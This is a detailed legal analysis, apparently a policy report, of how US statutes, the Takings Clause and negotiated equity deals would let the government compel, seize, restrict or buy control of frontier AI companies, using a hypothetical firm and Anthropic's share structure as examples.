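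The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted an authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, whereas the DPA expressly grants a power to compel, so the Pentagon would have a stronger case than the FBI did. An order to retrain a model would also raise a free-speech question, because the courts have not settled whether a company's choices about how its model behaves are a form of expression.

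Larkfield could probably raise the same objection to a demand for a copy of the weights as to a demand for retraining, because it sells access to its model and has never sold the model itself. A company that publishes its weights could not make this argument, though handing over a copy would also harm it less.

Larkfield might still choose not to fight. Because refusing is a crime, Bullock expected a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to temporarily block the order. Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. Such a threat may work better under an unclear statute than a clear one, because the company cannot be sure that refusing would be safe.

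### Statutes that let the government take possession

Congress has left other seizure powers on the books. They do not expire with the DPA, and lawyers wrote them with factories in mind.

Section 18 of the 1948 Selective Service Act lets the president, even in peacetime, order "articles or materials" from companies if Congress has authorised the government to buy them "exclusively for the use of the armed forces". If a company refuses the order, fails to fill it on time or will not supply the required quality, the president may "take immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility" of that company and operate it. The owner has a right to fair and just compensation.

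A data centre is clearly a "facility". It is less clear that a model is an "article", because customers normally use one over the internet, which makes it look like a service, and section 18 does not mention services. Congress added services to the DPA's allocation clause only in 1991. Larkfield's lawyers would argue that Congress knows how to cover services and did not do so in section 18. The government could reply that it was ordering a working copy of the model on a set of drives, which is an article in the ordinary sense. The government would also have to show that Congress had authorised this purchase exclusively for the armed forces, which would be difficult for a product that banks and schools also buy.

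Larkfield could avoid a seizure under section 18 by filling the order, because the government can take possession only if the company fails to fill it. Larkfield would keep control of its buildings, but the army would still get what it wanted. A company that rents all its computing from a cloud provider may have no plant worth seizing, and the provider itself has not refused an order.

Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, has a similar provision for "time of war or when war is imminent". The president may order "necessary products or materials" of a type that a company usually produces or that is "capable of being produced" by it. If the company refuses, he may take over a plant equipped to manufacture arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or one that the defence secretary thinks could readily be converted to do so. The phrase "capable of being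 produced" answers part of the objection about new products, since Larkfield could retrain its model. "Manufacture" is a poor description of what a data centre does, but the appeals court in the Montgomery Ward case found that a department store engaged in "production". That ruling came in wartime, and this provision applies only during war or when war is imminent.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 applies once the president proclaims "a state or threat of war involving the United States". He may then close any "facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control it in return for just compensation. These powers end no later than six months after the war or threat does. The Act's definition of wire communication includes the facilities and services incidental to sending signals by cable.

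The government could argue that the statute covers a data centre that receives questions and returns answers over fibre-optic lines. A judge would have reason to reject that reading, because it would also cover every office with a computer network. A data centre mostly computes, and the cables that carry its traffic usually belong to someone else. The government could more easily apply the statute to those cables. A president who wanted to stop Larkfield's model from reaching the public could order the network operators to close the lines that serve it, without touching the data centre. That would shut down the business but would not give the government the model.

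Section 706 lets the president decide whether closure or control is necessary for national security. In 1919 the Supreme Court refused to second-guess a similar judgement about telephone lines. Larkfield would therefore have a stronger case arguing that the section's wording does not cover it than arguing that the president was wrong about the danger.

### Statutes that impose secrecy

A government worried about spies may care more about keeping a model's design secret than about owning the model. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets it impose secrecy on inventions in patent applications. If a defence agency concludes that publishing an invention "would be detrimental to the national security", the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order normally lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it, and inventors can claim compensation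 for the damage it causes.

The statute works through the patent system, but AI companies protect model weights as trade secrets rather than patenting them. Larkfield might receive a secrecy order if it applied for a patent on a new training method, but the Act would give officials little to act on if it never applied. The statute therefore reaches least the companies that guard their work most closely, though those companies also publish nothing for it to stop.

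The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further because it does not depend on an application. It controls "Restricted Data", which it defines as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of such material to produce energy. Information in these categories is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from public sources. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

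If tests showed that Larkfield's model could produce a workable nuclear bomb design, the government could argue that the weights contain Restricted Data. It could then prosecute anyone who knowingly passed the weights to a foreign power and ask a court to block their release. No court has ruled on whether a model "contains" a design that it can generate on request. Even if a court ruled that it does, Larkfield could probably remove the nuclear knowledge and release the rest, since most of what a frontier model contains has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. No similar statute covers dangerous software in general, so Congress would have to pass one before officials could treat a model as secret because it is good at hacking.

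### Emergency economic powers and the tariff ruling

Presidents impose most foreign sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute on which the *Dames & Moore* decision was partly based. The president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He may then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

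The statute can affect an American company. If a fund in the Gulf held 6% of Larkfield, the president could freeze that stake. He could also bar Larkfield from serving customers in a named country or from dealing with a supplier. The theft of its weights by Chinese spies would count as a foreign threat, but a domestic attack would not. The statute exempts "information or informational materials" from its import and export controls. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and a company that publishes its weights could try the same argument.

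IEEPA allows the government to take title to property, rather than just freeze it, only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has suffered a foreign attack. Even then, the property must belong to foreign persons, organisations or countries that took part. The power does not extend to an American company with American owners, however serious the emergency.

The Supreme Court discouraged creative readings of IEEPA in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. Trump had used the statute to impose tariffs on most of the world, arguing that a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that the statute's long list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties, and that no earlier president had found a tariff power in it in almost 50 years.

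If "regulate" does not include taxing imports, a president will have trouble persuading the same justices that it includes acquiring a domestic company. The point about history also applies to the DPA. No president has used Title I to make a software company rebuild its product, and a judge could treat that as evidence that Congress did not grant the power to do so.

The ruling's wider reach is less certain. Rozenshtein links it to the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear words from Congress before they read a vague statute as granting vast power. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on that doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Tariffs are also taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, whereas Congress wrote the DPA specifically to let presidents give orders to companies. Rozenshtein accepts this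 difference and concludes that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. The ruling therefore helps Larkfield most against forced retraining or an outright takeover under vague emergency language, and hardly at all against an order to serve the army first.

### What three proposals in Congress would add

None of these statutes gives the government a general power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Members of Congress have made three proposals to change this. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

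The proposals differ in how much they would require of a company like Larkfield. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require Larkfield to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how quickly a model's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

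A company keeps its model when a regulator blocks the release. If the regulator refused to approve Larkfield's next release, Larkfield would still own the weights, and its shareholders would still choose the directors. It could fix the fault and apply again, or sell its older models in the meantime. An official who wanted to run the blocked model for the army, hand it to a rival or collect the profits would need another statute. Larkfield could also cite the new law against a seizure, because Congress would have studied dangerous models and chosen to block them rather than seize them.

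Such a power could still give officials considerable control. A regulator with wide discretion might hint that approval would come sooner if Larkfield dropped its limits on military use. The government could then obtain through licensing what the Pentagon may not be able to compel under the DPA. Placing evaluators at the company and limiting its next training run would involve the government further in the company's main decisions. The extent of this control would depend largely on whether the final text listed the grounds for refusal, set a deadline for decisions and allowed an appeal to a court.

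## What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". It requires the government to pay for a lawful seizure but does not forbid one, so if Congress authorised a takeover of Larkfield, the shareholders could dispute the amount but could not use the clause to keep the company. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that an owner cannot get an injunction against an authorised taking if he can sue for compensation afterwards.

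The words "for public use" restrain the government very little. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), five justices let a Connecticut city take family homes for a private redevelopment scheme because the city expected it to bring jobs and tax revenue. A government that said it needed a model for defence, or had to keep it from criminals, would easily meet that standard.

### Suing for money or for the company's return

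An owner who wants payment sues in the US Court of Federal Claims in Washington, under the Tucker Act of 1887. Larkfield would sue for the taking of its buildings or weights, and its shareholders would sue for the taking of their shares. Either would have six years to file. A judge, without a jury, would decide whether the government had taken property and what it was worth, and would add interest from the day of the taking.

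To challenge an unauthorised seizure, the owner instead asks an ordinary federal court to declare that the officials had no power to act and to order them to stop, as the steel companies did in 1952. Truman's lawyers said the companies should wait and claim compensation. Justice Black answered that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover any money for property that officials had taken unlawfully.

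Later judges have narrowed that gap. In *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that officials doing their normal jobs can cause a taking even if they misread the law. But another statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while the owner has a suit over the same facts pending elsewhere. Larkfield would probably seek the injunction first and sue for money later if necessary, since the six-year filing deadline leaves time for both.

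### Occupied data centres

Larkfield would have its easiest claim to compensation if the government occupied its data centres, because courts treat physical appropriation as a taking even when the government has a good reason and the loss is small. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took farm owners' property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections, which would help the government if Congress placed evaluators inside AI companies.

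The government also has to pay when it takes control and leaves the managers in place. In May 1943 the US government took possession of most of the country's coal mines to stop a strike. The Pewee Coal Company's managers kept running its mine as government agents, with signs that read "United States Property!" The government later argued that it had never really taken the mine. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), eight years after the seizure, the Supreme Court rejected that argument and, by five votes to four, made the government pay the company $2,241.26 for the loss from a wage rise it had imposed.

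An AI company would also want payment for the customers it lost. In 1942 the army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, kept most of its workers and washed soldiers' clothes there until 1946. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public and its customers went elsewhere. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Court held that the army had to pay for any lasting loss of the company's customer base as well as rent for the building. If the army ran its own work in Larkfield's data centres for a year, Larkfield's customers would move to a rival within days, and *Kimball Laundry* would be Larkfield's best authority for claiming that loss.

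That argument may fail for a company that rents its computing. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year, and a customer called Omnia lost a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Court denied Omnia compensation because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. If officials took over a cloud provider's data centre, the provider would have a claim. Larkfield would too if it leased part of the building, but probably not if it had only a contract for computing services.

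### Copied weights

A copied model is harder to classify. The closest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which concerned research data that the chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. It reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to such property, and that an owner loses that right once others are allowed to use the secret.

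Monsanto won only in part, because the result depended on what the agency had promised. The law guaranteed confidentiality for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing that data or using it to assess a rival's product could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after 1978, because the law by then openly permitted such uses and the company submitted its data anyway. The same reasoning would apply to a model that Larkfield submitted for the voluntary government review. If the terms promised that officials would only test the model, running it for the army could be a taking. If the terms allowed other government uses, Larkfield would have agreed to those uses by submitting the model.

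If marshals copied the weights without asking, Larkfield would compare itself to the raisin growers in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Federal officials had required the growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. Eight of the nine justices found that this was a physical taking. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home". But unlike the growers, who lost the raisins they handed over, Larkfield would still have its model and could go on selling access to it. No court has decided whether copying a model counts as a physical taking.

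Even if Larkfield proved a taking, it might not collect much, because compensation depends on the owner's loss. If the copy stayed in a guarded building and the army had never been a customer, the loss might be no more than a fair licence fee. But if the copy leaked, Larkfield could claim most of what the model had been worth.

### A model barred from sale

The government would probably owe nothing for keeping a model off the market. Courts decide whether most regulations require compensation by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much the owner lost, how far the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind its investment, and what kind of action the government took. In that case, the city refused to let a railroad company build an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal because the station was a landmark. The company lost, partly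 because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station.

Larkfield would point to the billions it had spent on training and to the fact that the order named only one company. The government would reply that Larkfield could still sell its older models and could hardly claim to be surprised, because AI companies tell investors that their technology may be very dangerous. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, for example, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

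The wartime precedent also favours the government. In October 1942 it ordered most gold mines to close so that their miners would dig copper and other metals needed for the war. The owners sued for their losses. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court awarded them nothing, because the government had not occupied the mines or used any of their equipment. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court also found that Congress's ban on selling old objects made with eagle feathers was not a taking, since their owners could still keep them, give them away or charge people to see them. In a 1992 case about building on a beach, it added that people who own goods for sale should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless.

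The government would therefore have to pay rent for a month's use of Larkfield's data centre, but it could probably destroy the commercial value of Larkfield's best model without paying anything.

### A compelled change to a model

If the army used the Defense Production Act to order a version of the model without its usual refusals, it would pay for the work as a customer. A dispute over compensation would mostly concern harm that this payment did not cover, such as researchers resigning in protest or customers losing trust in the company. Courts usually do not award compensation for such side effects. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the army had taken a family's farmland for a weapons testing ground. The family was paid for the land, but the Court denied compensation for the corn business they could not restart elsewhere. Larkfield could cite *Kimball Laundry*, but in that case the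 army took over the business and ran it, while here it would be buying a product.

A general rule requiring every company's model to refuse certain requests would be ordinary regulation, and Larkfield would have to bear the cost. In either case, the company's main objection might be moral, and the Takings Clause doesn't require the government to pay a company for having to build something it thinks is wrong.

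### Patents and copyrights

Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the government can use a patented invention without a licence, and the patent owner can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The section also covers contractors working for the government with its consent. If Larkfield had patented a training method, the Pentagon could let a rival use it on a defence project, and Larkfield would have no claim against the rival.

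Officials can use this power as a threat. In October 2001, after someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists, the government suggested that it might buy generic copies of Bayer's patented antibiotic Cipro. Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 a pill to 95 cents.

A similar rule applies to copyrights, which protect the code that Larkfield's engineers write. The weights may not be copyrightable, because American copyright protects only the work of human authors and an automated process produces the weights. Section 1498 does not mention trade secrets, so a company that protects its weights as trade secrets would rely on *Monsanto* instead.

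### How courts set the price

Just compensation normally means market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1910 that courts should ask what the owner has lost, not what the taker has gained. If Larkfield's model would help the army win a war, the government would not have to pay extra for that benefit unless private buyers would have paid for it too.

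For a listed company, a court would start with the share price, so the amount owed could depend heavily on the valuation date. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) reports that the shares reached $122.14 during trading on 3 December and puts the company's value at nearly $2.2 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares, so the company would have cost about $1.6 trillion at the 20 November price. A Chinese newspaper report from 3 December, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), gave a value of only $1.57 trillion at a similar share price, probably because it left out a large class of non-voting shares. In a full takeover, the government would have to pay the owners of those shares too.

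The shareholders would ask for more than the market price, because buyers of whole companies usually pay a premium. If a court accepted a 30% premium, the government would have to pay almost $2.9 trillion for Anthropic.

But the price can also fall before the seizure, sometimes because the government has lawfully limited what the owner can earn from the property. The government can then take it for less. In 1944 the army requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a trading company that had been holding it in the hope of higher prices after the war. The company wanted 22 cents a pound, but in *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950) the Supreme Court awarded the wartime ceiling price of less than 7 cents.

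Courts have a rule against driving down the price of property by threatening to take it. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961) that a court must disregard any fall in value that the coming seizure caused after the government committed itself to the project. Owners may find it hard to prove that date.

Suppose Larkfield is worth $300 billion in January. In February the president suggests that the country should own it, and its value falls to $240 billion. In April a regulator lawfully blocks its next model, and its value falls to $150 billion. In June Congress begins to pass a takeover bill, and its value falls to $130 billion. Officials take the shares in September. A court would probably add back the $20 billion lost in June. It might also add back the $60 billion lost in February if the shareholders could show that the president had already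 settled on a takeover. It would probably not add back the $90 billion lost in April unless they proved that the regulator had acted to make the company cheaper. If the court added back only June's loss, the government might pay about $150 billion, half of what the company was worth in January.

### Taking only the shares that carry control

In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's listing, Porcaro proposed a way for the government to pay much less. He began with a company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each, all with equal votes. The government could take every share for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and appoint the board. In the second case, the other shareholders would keep 49% but lose control, and they might sue on the ground that the government had in effect taken their shares too. Porcaro thinks they would have a fair case if the government shut the company down,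 and a weaker one if it ran the business much as before.

Many technology companies separate voting control from financial ownership. According to Porcaro, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 61% of the votes. A nonprofit with 26% of OpenAI's stock appoints OpenAI's whole board. At Anthropic, two shares give control of the company but no claim on its profits, and Porcaro asked what the government would owe if it took only those two shares.

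Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the company's shares began trading, confirms his description. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds the Class T stock and can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders, holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to the filing, neither class has any economic rights. Zinner explains that in practice the trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders choose three.

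The public buys Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9% of the general vote. Amazon owns about 14.6% of the company and Google about 13.4%, in Class N shares that normally have no vote. Buying 51% of Anthropic would cost more than $1.1 trillion and would not give the government control, because the founders could outvote it even if it bought every Class A share.

The company adopted this structure to commit itself legally to safety while still letting investors profit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). To keep control away from people with money at stake, it put control in shares that pay nothing, which might make that control cheap for the government to seize.

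The government would need both the Class T and Class F shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so Class T alone would give the government a board majority that they could undo. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears if the Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days. If officials seized that share and five founders resigned from the LLC in protest, it might lapse, although a court would first have to decide whether the rule still applied once the LLC had lost the share. The government would still appoint four directors through Class T.

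### What control is worth

Porcaro thinks the government would have to pay for the two shares, since control of Anthropic is worth something, though perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company then hoped to list. He expects the ordinary shareholders to have a surprisingly weak claim, because they would keep their shares and had no control to lose. The filing also warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests, and Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, may put its mission ahead of their returns.

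The government's lawyers could also cite *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003). Washington State had required lawyers to pool small sums they held for clients and give the interest to legal aid. The Supreme Court assumed this was a taking but awarded no compensation, because the clients could not have earned any interest on their own. The trust could not have made money from its share either.

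The founders' lawyers would ask what a private buyer would pay to choose the board of a company worth $2.2 trillion. Buyers of whole companies pay a premium largely for control, and a 30% premium for Anthropic would be $660 billion. The government's lawyers might prefer to compare the prices of shares with and without votes. Porcaro notes that Alphabet's non-voting stock trades at only a slight discount, and a 5% discount would value Anthropic's votes at $110 billion. But a few extra votes at Alphabet do not let anyone run the company, so that comparison probably understates what the founders would lose. If the shares had no real market because nobody could sell them, the judge would have to use another method, which courts may do when market value is too hard to find or using it would be plainly unjust.

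A judge might also reject the idea that the government had taken only two shares. In *Pewee Coal*, the government took no shares but still had to pay because it had taken over the business. If officials used Anthropic's board to turn the company over to military work, the Class A shareholders could argue that the government had taken the use of the whole company. According to the filing, a public benefit corporation still has to weigh its shareholders' financial interests along with its mission, and the shareholders never agreed to let a government ignore those interests. Porcaro himself thinks a court might be sceptical of such a novel seizure.

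Besides compensation, the government might have to cover a seized company's spending commitments. Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company raised about $117 billion from its listing and a private sale of shares, so it could pay for a while. But if customers and researchers left after a seizure and investors would not put in more money, the government would have to pay or let the company default.

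### Who would find the money

Congress could provide the money in the same law that authorised the takeover, but it would not have to. A permanent appropriation called the Judgment Fund has paid most court judgments against the United States since 1956, and it has no upper limit. After *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), health insurers could collect about $12 billion that the government had promised them, even though Congress had refused for years to provide the money. If a president seized a data centre under an existing statute, its owner could sue, win and collect without another vote in Congress.

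The fund pays only after a judgment or settlement, so officials cannot use it to buy a company. The Antideficiency Act also forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided. If a president planned to spend $2 trillion without asking Congress, a judge would have good reason to doubt that Congress had authorised the seizure. Congress could also bar the fund from paying a particular claim. The government would still have a constitutional duty to pay, but courts cannot draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation, so the owner might win a judgment and not be paid.

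### How far the bill would deter a government

Hundreds of billions of dollars is a large sum even for the United States, which spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, but Congress has approved more in a crisis. In March 2020 it passed a Covid relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, close to Anthropic's value in December 2026, with a Senate vote of 96–0. The government could also sell the shares later, so its real loss would be the interest on the borrowing and any fall in the company's value. The price alone would probably not stop a takeover in a crisis that frightened Congress as much as Covid did.

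In calmer times, having to pay compensation would most deter a government that wants the company's wealth, because a fair price for the shares already includes the profits that investors expect. To gain from a seizure, such a government would have to avoid paying, as it would under Senator Sanders's proposed 50% tax, payable in shares. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Somin, 2026) argues that this tax would violate the Takings Clause, because stock is private property and taking half of it is confiscation, just as taking half of someone's house would be. Sanders's supporters could reply that the Supreme Court does not treat ordinary taxes as takings. A levy that only a few companies pay, in shares, looks more like the demand for 47% of the raisin growers' crop, but no court has ruled on such a levy.

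Having to pay compensation is a weaker deterrent when the government wants security or to prevent misuse. It could keep a dangerous model off the market for little or nothing, and might pay only a licence fee for a copy of the weights. Even a large award would come late. After their businesses were seized, Kimball Laundry's owners waited seven years for the Supreme Court's ruling and the Pewee Coal Company waited eight. By then, most of the officials who ordered the seizures had left office.

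The price the government would have to pay gives almost no protection to a company that needs rescue, because its shares may be worth very little by then. Shareholders of AIG and Fannie Mae have recovered little in court since the 2008 rescues.

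## Government stakes taken by agreement

A government that would have to pay for any shares it took from a company can instead ask the company to hand them over. Since June 2025, the Trump administration has obtained shares or special rights in more than 30 companies, formally with their consent.

That consent removes much of the protection Larkfield would have against a seizure. The Takings Clause covers property the government takes, and an owner who signs shares away by contract has usually given up any claim under the clause. If the government later breaks the contract, the owner can sue for breach, but only over the terms he accepted. Monsanto similarly lost part of its 1984 case because it had submitted its data knowing how the agency might use it.

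A company's agreement doesn't give officials powers that Congress has withheld, so they still need authority to spend public money on shares. But a federal court will consider whether they have that authority only if somebody with standing sues, meaning somebody who has suffered a concrete injury that a ruling could repair. The steel companies had standing in 1952 because Truman had seized their mills. When a board has agreed to a deal, the company is the party most affected, but it has no wish to sue.

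### What the government has obtained

The Trump administration had made 34 equity deals by 2 October 2026, according to Smitson (2026) in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, which compares the latest, a Pentagon stake in a tungsten business, to a golden share. The count comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such deals. Its *Government Ownership Dashboard* includes golden shares and options to buy stock, but leaves out investments by the US International Development Finance Corporation because Congress expressly authorised those in 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* includes those investments and puts the total at $26.7 billion across thirty announced deals.

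Intel accounts for about a third of that money. In August 2025 the chipmaker gave the government about 10% of its stock in return for the release of $8.9 billion in grants it had already won, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking. The deal valued the stock at $20.47 a share, below the market price. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, but it can buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories. Intel also received something new for its shares, as Fortune (2026) reports that the deal cancelled the clawback and profit-sharing terms of an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

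Court papers show how the government obtained Intel's agreement, according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, and Tan met him in the Oval Office on 11 August. Later that month a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary sent to the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could say no but added that "rejection will have consequences" which he could not predict. The minutes record that the directors did not find the proposed terms attractive, but they approved the deal two days later.

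Other companies received new money. In July 2025 the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. The 15% stake made the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. The government also promised MP Materials a minimum price well above the market rate. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2.013 billion to IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other firms working on quantum computing in exchange for shares. The government's stake in GlobalFoundries is reportedly 1% (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

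The legal basis for some of these purchases is weak. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, points out that the Commerce Department has based more than a dozen deals on the CHIPS Act, which does not expressly authorise the government to hold shares. The department can reply that the Act lets the commerce secretary make agreements on terms he considers appropriate, and that those terms can include shares. The defence policy bill pending in August 2026 would explicitly authorise the Pentagon to take stakes. Lincicome, who works at the Cato Institute, reads that as a sign that the Pentagon has lacked clear authority until now.

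In June 2025 the US government got a golden share in US Steel without giving the company any money. The share was a condition of the administration allowing the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy US Steel for about $15 billion. The president could have refused, because a permanent section of the Defense Production Act lets him block foreign purchases. The share pays no dividends, but it lets the president appoint a director and veto plans to close plants, move the headquarters or shift production abroad. Later that year, according to Lincicome, the administration used the share to stop US Steel from ending production at an old plant in Illinois.

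In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from selling a less powerful AI chip, the H20, in China. In December the administration let it sell more advanced chips there in return for what the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) describes as 25% of the profits. Reason asks whether a national security worry disappears when a company pays enough. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 statute forbids charging fees for export licence applications, so Nvidia might well have won a lawsuit, but it preferred to make the sales. In January 2026 the administration avoided the constitutional ban by imposing a 25% import tariff that applied to such chips as they passed through the United States.

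### Who can challenge a deal

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is challenging the company's sale of a 10% stake to the US government. His *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), filed in Delaware on 5 March, names Intel's directors, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department as defendants. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any money he wins goes to the company. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that Paisner calls the deal an "extortionary" seizure, and that the department had the case moved to federal court on 10 April. Intel's lawyers have asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

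A derivative plaintiff must normally ask the directors to sue first, or show that asking would be pointless, and courts presume that directors acted in good faith. The notes that are Paisner's best evidence of government coercion could also help the directors' defence. If the government really did threaten Intel with unpredictable consequences, a sensible board might well decide to give up 10% of the company to avoid them.

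Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists the case under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside an action that an agency had no authority to take. The Act does not provide damages, so a complete victory over the government might unwind the deal, giving Intel its shares back and leaving the parties to argue over the $8.9 billion.

A rival would find it harder to sue. Lincicome cites reports that when Apple's chief executive asked for a tariff exemption, Trump and Lutnick pressed him to have chips made in Intel's factories. A competing manufacturer that lost Apple's order would have a concrete injury, but it would have to prove that the government's stake in Intel caused the loss. It might also need favours from the same officials. Ordinary taxpayers have almost no chance, since the Supreme Court has refused since 1923 to let people sue merely because the government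 is spending their taxes unlawfully.

Outsiders may not see the terms. Intel has to disclose much about its ownership because its shares are publicly traded, but Fortune notes that federal stakes in private companies don't appear in public securities filings. If Larkfield is private and its investors approve of the deal, it could give the government a veto over its releases without the public learning the details.

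### AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The main American court rulings on government stakes in companies that had little choice but to agree came out of the financial crisis. On 16 September 2008, when the insurance company AIG was hours from bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend it $85 billion in return for 79.9% of its equity. AIG's board accepted. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, later sued for at least $25 billion.

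In *Starr International v. United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the government had acted unlawfully, because the Federal Reserve Act let it lend money and charge interest but not demand ownership of the borrower. He rejected the AIG board's vote for the deal as a defence, because the government had so much more bargaining power that it could dictate the terms. But he awarded the shareholders nothing, because he found that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worthless.

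The shareholders appealed. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that any claim over the equity belonged to AIG, because the company had issued the shares and the shareholders' losses followed from that. The court therefore threw out the finding of illegality the shareholders had won, without deciding whether it was right. AIG's board had decided in January 2013 not to sue.

If Larkfield were about to run out of money and the government offered a loan in return for most of its shares, the shareholders might prove that the demand was illegal and still recover nothing. Under Wheeler's reasoning on damages, they would have no loss to recover, because their shares would have been worthless without the loan. If Larkfield were profitable, they could show a real loss, since the shares would have kept their value without the deal. They would still face the problem that defeated Starr on appeal, because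 the claim would belong to the company, whose board had agreed to the deal.

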